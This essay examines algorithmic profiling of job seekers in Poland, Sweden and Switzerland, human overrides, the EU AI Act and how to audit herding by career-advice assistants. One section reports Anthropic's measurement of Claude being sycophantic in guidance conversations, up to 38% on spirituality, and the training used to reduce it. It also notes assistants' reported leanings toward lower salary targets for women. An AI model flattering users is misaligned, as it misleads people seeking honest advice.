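Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how a counsellor interviewed each person and software scored 24 answers. Eight answers, such as age, sex and disability, came from existing records, and the counsellor ticked the rest from fixed lists. The software then put the person in one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of support. People in the third, about a third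 of the unemployed, could not apply for most programmes, and the few open to them seldom ran.

Counsellors could change the profile, and 49.3% did so at least once. But each change needed a typed justification, and a message reminded the counsellor that the system registered all changes. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 the average counsellor had 234 clients, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, according to the ministry's records.

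Disagreeing with the computer therefore took more time than agreeing, and it left a record that a supervisor could question. In the Austrian case, the court counted a similar log as a safeguard, because managers could use it to find caseworkers who accepted every score. The effect of a log depends on which choice staff have to defend. If the Polish software had also required counsellors to give reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed, accepting the result would no longer have been the easier choice.

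At this rate, human review corrects few mistakes. If a model put 10% of people in the wrong profile and staff changed 0.58% of all cases, always correctly, 94% of the mistakes would remain. Everyone who gave the same answers would be put in the same wrong profile.

The figure also understates how much influence staff had, because they chose what to enter into the computer. The 22 options for obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills if she thought it was hygiene. Some staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score was. A service that counts only overrides will miss caseworkers who influence the result through the answers they enter, for better or worse.

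Job seekers could hardly check the result either. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the answer options so that people couldn't tailor their replies to get more help. Some of the job seekers the researchers interviewed did not know they had been profiled.

### How Poland's system ended

Several outside bodies examined the system, and each found something different.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, wanted to know how the scoring worked, but the ministry refused to release the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against the ministry in 2016. Panoptykon then published the questions and the points for each answer, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This helped people understand their profiles and helped some game them.

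AlgorithmWatch reports that the national audit office examined the results of profiling and found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women and men differently, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. Those groups may have found it harder to get work, so the pattern doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. The pattern still did harm because people in the third profile received almost no support.

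The government's own evaluation found that 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Yet their staff accepted more than 99% of the results, so a low override rate is poor evidence that staff trust a system.

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the law in court in December 2016. On 6 June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that parliament could not let a minister decide how job centres assigned profiles, because the constitution requires a statute to settle what information the state collects about people (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). The Tribunal gave the government up to 12 months to fix the problem.

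It rejected the commissioner's other main complaint, that people had no separate way to appeal against their profile. The labour minister had argued that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation nobody had recorded, which was true only because the ministry had designed the interview that way. The minister also said that people could ask for a new profile, but a companion decision by the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018) found that the regulation did not clearly give them that right.

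In the same decision, the Tribunal listed flaws that it could not rule on for procedural reasons. Anyone who refused profiling lost their registration as unemployed. The permission for staff to correct the computer's decisions appeared only in a manual, so Poland's human check had no basis in law and the ministry could have withdrawn it by revising the manual.

The government scrapped profiling in 2019. The ruling forced it to act but wasn't the only cause, since newspaper reports cited by the Tribunal show that the ministry was already discussing reform in 2016 and an end to compulsory profiling in January 2017. The system ran for about five years, whereas the Austrian regulator stopped a compulsory launch before it happened. As in Austria, the case was decided on the legal basis for using personal data, and the judges did not rule on whether the scores were accurate or fair.

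### Places where staff ignored the score

By contrast, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* reports a randomised trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a statistical system meant to help them choose programmes for job seekers. Half of the caseworkers in several employment offices got the system, and they kept full discretion. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that in Flanders the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people who got counselling. Counsellors also seemed to know useful things about people's prospects that the data did not contain.

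The Swedish government research institute IFAU (2014) surveyed staff about an earlier assessment tool. Many caseworkers found it of little use and complained of too little time and unclear instructions. Less experienced staff used it more. Local managers believed that caseworkers gave the tool more weight than the caseworkers reported. This difference matters for a court or regulator that relies on managers to describe how staff use a score.

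If staff ignore a score, their mistakes are no longer correlated, because each caseworker makes their own. The agency has then paid for a score that does neither harm nor good.

### When overruling makes things worse

Sweden's later tool gives the best evidence on whether human corrections are right. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. The tool used 26 pieces of information to predict whether someone would find work within six months, then recommended either searching alone or joining a support programme. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

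Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases. The rate was 9.3% when the model recommended searching alone and 53.7% when it recommended a programme. The 53.7% is probably too high because the data don't record every decision. Rambjer often had to count people as searching alone if no programme began within three months, but some of them may have found a job or started a programme late.

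Job seekers booked a meeting time without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so the pairing was close to random. This made it possible to compare caseworkers who often departed from the model with those who seldom did. The comparison used the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months, which should be higher for caseworkers who are good at spotting people who don't need help. If the people left to search alone had been chosen at random, about 55.6% would have found work.

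| Who chose the people to search alone | Share who found work, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | +0.5 points |
| The model with the agency's cut-offs | +1.8 points |
| The model's own ranking | +2.8 points |

Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model as the agency used it. The agency lost another point because its own rule favoured people who had been out of work longer when assigning programmes, and an audit of the model alone would have missed that loss.

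Caseworkers may have had another aim, such as sending people to the programmes that would help them most. But an average amount of overruling also cut the share of all job seekers in full-time work after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After a year the estimated drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The Swedish agency put its model's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random guessing. A manual check found that 20% to 25% of case files mentioned a job or a course of study that the registers had missed, so the agency had trained the model partly on cases wrongly recorded as failures. It replaced the model in April 2023. Caseworkers usually did worse than this weak model, which is a bad sign for a safeguard that relies on their judgement.

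Caseworkers did no better on fairness. The model recommended immigrants for programmes too often compared with Swedish-born people who had similar chances of finding work. Caseworkers reduced that gap by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Swedish-born people then found less work, and immigrants' results did not change.

A score can also change what staff do without anyone overruling it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in which caseworkers first wrote down how long they expected each person to be unemployed. The software then showed them its prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients. The analysis covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

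The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people predicted to stay unemployed for a long time, but they put more effort into people with short predictions. They were more likely to see these clients again within a month, and the clients left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner attribute this to supervision. If the software predicts 60 days and the client is still unemployed after 120, the caseworker looks at fault, whereas nobody expects much when the prediction is 300 days. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not favour the clients they themselves expected to find work quickly, so ordinary cherry-picking doesn't explain the result. But the experiment did not directly test whether caseworkers feared blame.

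In Eva's town, a harmful loop began when the service gave less help to people with low scores. The service in Fribourg had a policy of giving these people more help, which a regulator who read only the policy would have approved, but its staff still moved their effort towards people with good prospects.

### What auditors and researchers could see

Only somebody with many people's records can notice that a score is wrong more often for one group. Who gets those records has depended largely on what each agency chose to release:

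- Rambjer had the Swedish agency's scores, recommendations and reasons for departing from them, linked to tax records of earnings. Fredriksson and Rambjer, in *Prediction versus discretion*, describe a project at IFAU that uses the same kinds of data.
- *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, which asks how well job seekers could understand the same agency's tool, had much less. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* relied on public documents and emails from the agency between November 2021 and October 2023.
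- Junquera and Kern (2024) compared Catalonia's profiling rules with machine-learning models, using a database from the Catalan employment office.
- In Poland, campaigners had to go to court for the scoring rules alone.

Close cooperation with an agency can make an evaluation less independent. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, objected that agency staff had helped to carry out an evaluation of a Swedish support programme, which it called incompatible with independence. The confederation also disliked the results, which it thought understated the programme's benefits. Its point about independence is still fair, but outsiders can't evaluate a programme without data.

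Public auditors sometimes focus on caseworkers rather than software. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, examined caseworkers because an earlier study had found that some were much better than others at getting people into work. It took this as a sign that job seekers got unequal service. The Swedish government told parliament in 2019/20 that the employment service needed a tool to distinguish between people with different job prospects. An algorithm treats similar cases alike, which appeals to auditors who worry about inconsistency, but it also repeats its errors across those cases.

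### Trials as a check on crowding

None of these checks could have detected congestion. Polish counsellors saw one client at a time, and the Tribunal considered legal questions. Even Rambjer's analysis assumes that one person's support has no effect on anyone else's chances, which simplifies the comparison but rules out congestion.

Trials in Denmark, Sweden and France measured crowding, which no auditor did. Their designs could detect effects on people who never received the advice, who have no score to contest and no caseworker to complain to. The Danish trial found that the gains faded as coverage rose, which a government needs to know before extending a pilot to the whole country.

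No rule required any of these trials. The agencies agreed to them, and the Danish employment ministry paid for one. A service has reasons to refuse a trial, since it must deliberately withhold advice from some people, wait a year or more for results, and risk learning that its new website does nothing. It also has no duty to act on the findings.

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown what the medicine does, so companies whose products don't work have to run trials too. In career advice, trials come mainly from services curious enough to want them, and those may well be the better-run ones.

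### Which duties the EU AI Act imposes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists in an annex. The list includes AI for recruitment or selection, including targeted job adverts and the filtering of applications, and AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. A model that determines who may join a training course probably falls under the second category, though a lawyer could dispute whether the course is "essential". Systems that do minor supporting tasks are exempt unless they profile individuals.

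The providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, check their data for bias and design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and must tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

These duties haven't started yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in this annex, as the National Law Review reports. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It also widens the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help auditors, who need data on ethnicity and disability to measure errors by group.

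Poland's system might not have been subject to these duties. The act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its results, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. If experts chose the points for each Polish answer, as seems likely, the software wasn't AI in the legal sense. Austria's model is harder to classify, because a statistical method estimated its coefficients from past records.

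The Polish case suggests that the act's oversight rule might achieve little even where it applies. The Polish software had an override button, the manual explained it and staff knew how to use it. The act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it, but this mostly concerns design and training. A rule could test whether the oversight works by requiring publication of how often staff disagree with the system, how long they spend on each case and how often they turn out to be right. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish frontline staff, supports this, finding that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected whether staff could supervise the algorithm.

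A general chat assistant that gives career advice is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and companies don't sell general assistants as tools for recruitment or for allocating benefits. The user also makes her own decision, rather than being selected by someone else. The company must still make clear that she is talking to an AI, and the makers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic" risks. These could in principle include steering a generation into the same few courses, but the EU's code of practice requires companies to consider four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Adding career herding to that list would be voluntary.

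An assistant's classification can change with its use. If an employment service adapted an assistant to decide who gets support, the assistant would become high-risk, and the service could take on the provider's legal duties. Tuite (2026) notes in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* that employment services are increasingly turning to language models, so this may soon matter. An assistant that only advised job seekers on the service's website might still fall outside the high-risk list. None of this applies to the planned GOV.UK assistant, since Britain is outside the EU.

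### What the providers check

No rule requires providers to check career advice, so the public depends on what they choose to publish. The fullest example is Anthropic's report on personal guidance, which mainly tests whether Claude agrees too readily. Anthropic used an automated classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

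Anthropic then worked out how users pressure Claude into agreeing, wrote artificial relationship conversations that followed those patterns, and used them in training. To test the next models, it gave them real conversations in which an earlier version had already given in, which makes changing course harder. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says other things changed between the versions too, so it can't attribute the improvement to the training alone.

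This is the quickest correction in this section. Anthropic found a fault, reduced it and published the figures within one release cycle, while Poland took five years to drop a system that many of its own job centres called useless. But Anthropic chose the fault, the measure and the subject itself, and it chose relationships, although careers supplied more than twice as many conversations. It plans further tests for high-stakes questions, many of which it found in law, parenting, health and finance.

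Sycophancy is also a fault within one conversation. A sycophancy classifier would pass 10,000 frank, well-reasoned answers even if every one recommended a master's degree in data science. Anthropic's post does not compare the advice that different users got. OpenAI's check of its pay estimates against national benchmarks has the same limit, because accurate estimates can still send too many people to one occupation. No provider seems to publish a measure of how concentrated its career advice is. The evidence that assistants share leanings towards AI careers and towards lower salary targets for women comes from outside researchers who sent them invented questions.

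Job platforms have measured how heavily applicants concentrate on the same vacancies, but only irregularly. The LinkedIn and Facebook experiments relied on counts of applicants per vacancy, but they were one-off studies published years later. Public employment services can count routinely. The Swedish unemployment insurance inspectorate tracks how many job referrals and suggestions the employment service sends out, and reports that suggestions have been rising while referrals have stopped growing (IAF, 2025). The next step would be to count how many suggestions name the same vacancy.

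### What a regulator would need to see

To detect herding, a regulator would need the share of similar users, such as undecided school leavers in one region, to whom an assistant recommends each occupation first. Call these shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. A standard way to sum them up is the effective number of occupations:

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

If an assistant spreads its first recommendations evenly over 20 occupations, the effective number of occupations is 20. Suppose a new version recommends AI work to half the users and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 19. It still recommends 20 occupations, and each answer looks reasonable, but the effective number drops to 3.8. A regulator could compare this figure before and after each release.

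Concentration isn't harmful in itself, since nursing can absorb far more people than a single course in game design. For congestion, the regulator would need the extra applicants per opening:

extra applicants per opening = *N* × *s* × *f* / *V*

Here *N* is the number of people who ask, *s* the share of them who get the recommendation, *f* the share of those who act on it and would not have done so anyway, and *V* the number of openings. If 100,000 people ask, 30% get the recommendation, *f* is 2% and there are 400 openings, the advice adds 1.5 applicants per opening. If *f* is 10%, it adds 7.5. The provider knows *N* and *s*, and an employment service or a university may know *V*. Nobody knows *f*, so a regulator would have to estimate it by following up users who agree to it or by introducing the assistant in some towns before others.

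| Harm | What to measure | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Effective number of occupations, by type of user and region | Provider |
| Congestion | Extra applicants per opening | Providers and public services together |
| Predictions that change outcomes | Predicted and actual results before each retraining, including for people whose score staff did not see | Employment service |
| Discrimination | Differences in advice to matched users, for each occupation | Anyone who can question the system |

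A public service can produce the third row most easily, because it already holds the records and only has to keep the old predictions. AMS deleted its data, so nobody can now produce that row for Austria.

A regulator could begin without the companies' help by sending every major assistant the same few thousand invented questions each month and publishing the share of answers that recommend each career. This would reveal any leaning that rival products have in common, which no single provider can see in its own data. The test would not show how many real people ask, what they reveal about themselves or how the assistant uses what it remembers about them, so the regulator would still need counts from the providers.

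Those counts need only be totals for each occupation and region, without names or conversations, and with the smallest groups left out to protect privacy. The harder problem is that the relevant powers are split among different bodies. Data protection authorities can demand information about personal data, but such totals are not personal data. Labour ministries know about vacancies but have no authority over chat assistants. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general models, and the 2026 amendment expanded its enforcement role, but it would have to decide that career advice was a systemic risk before asking for the counts.
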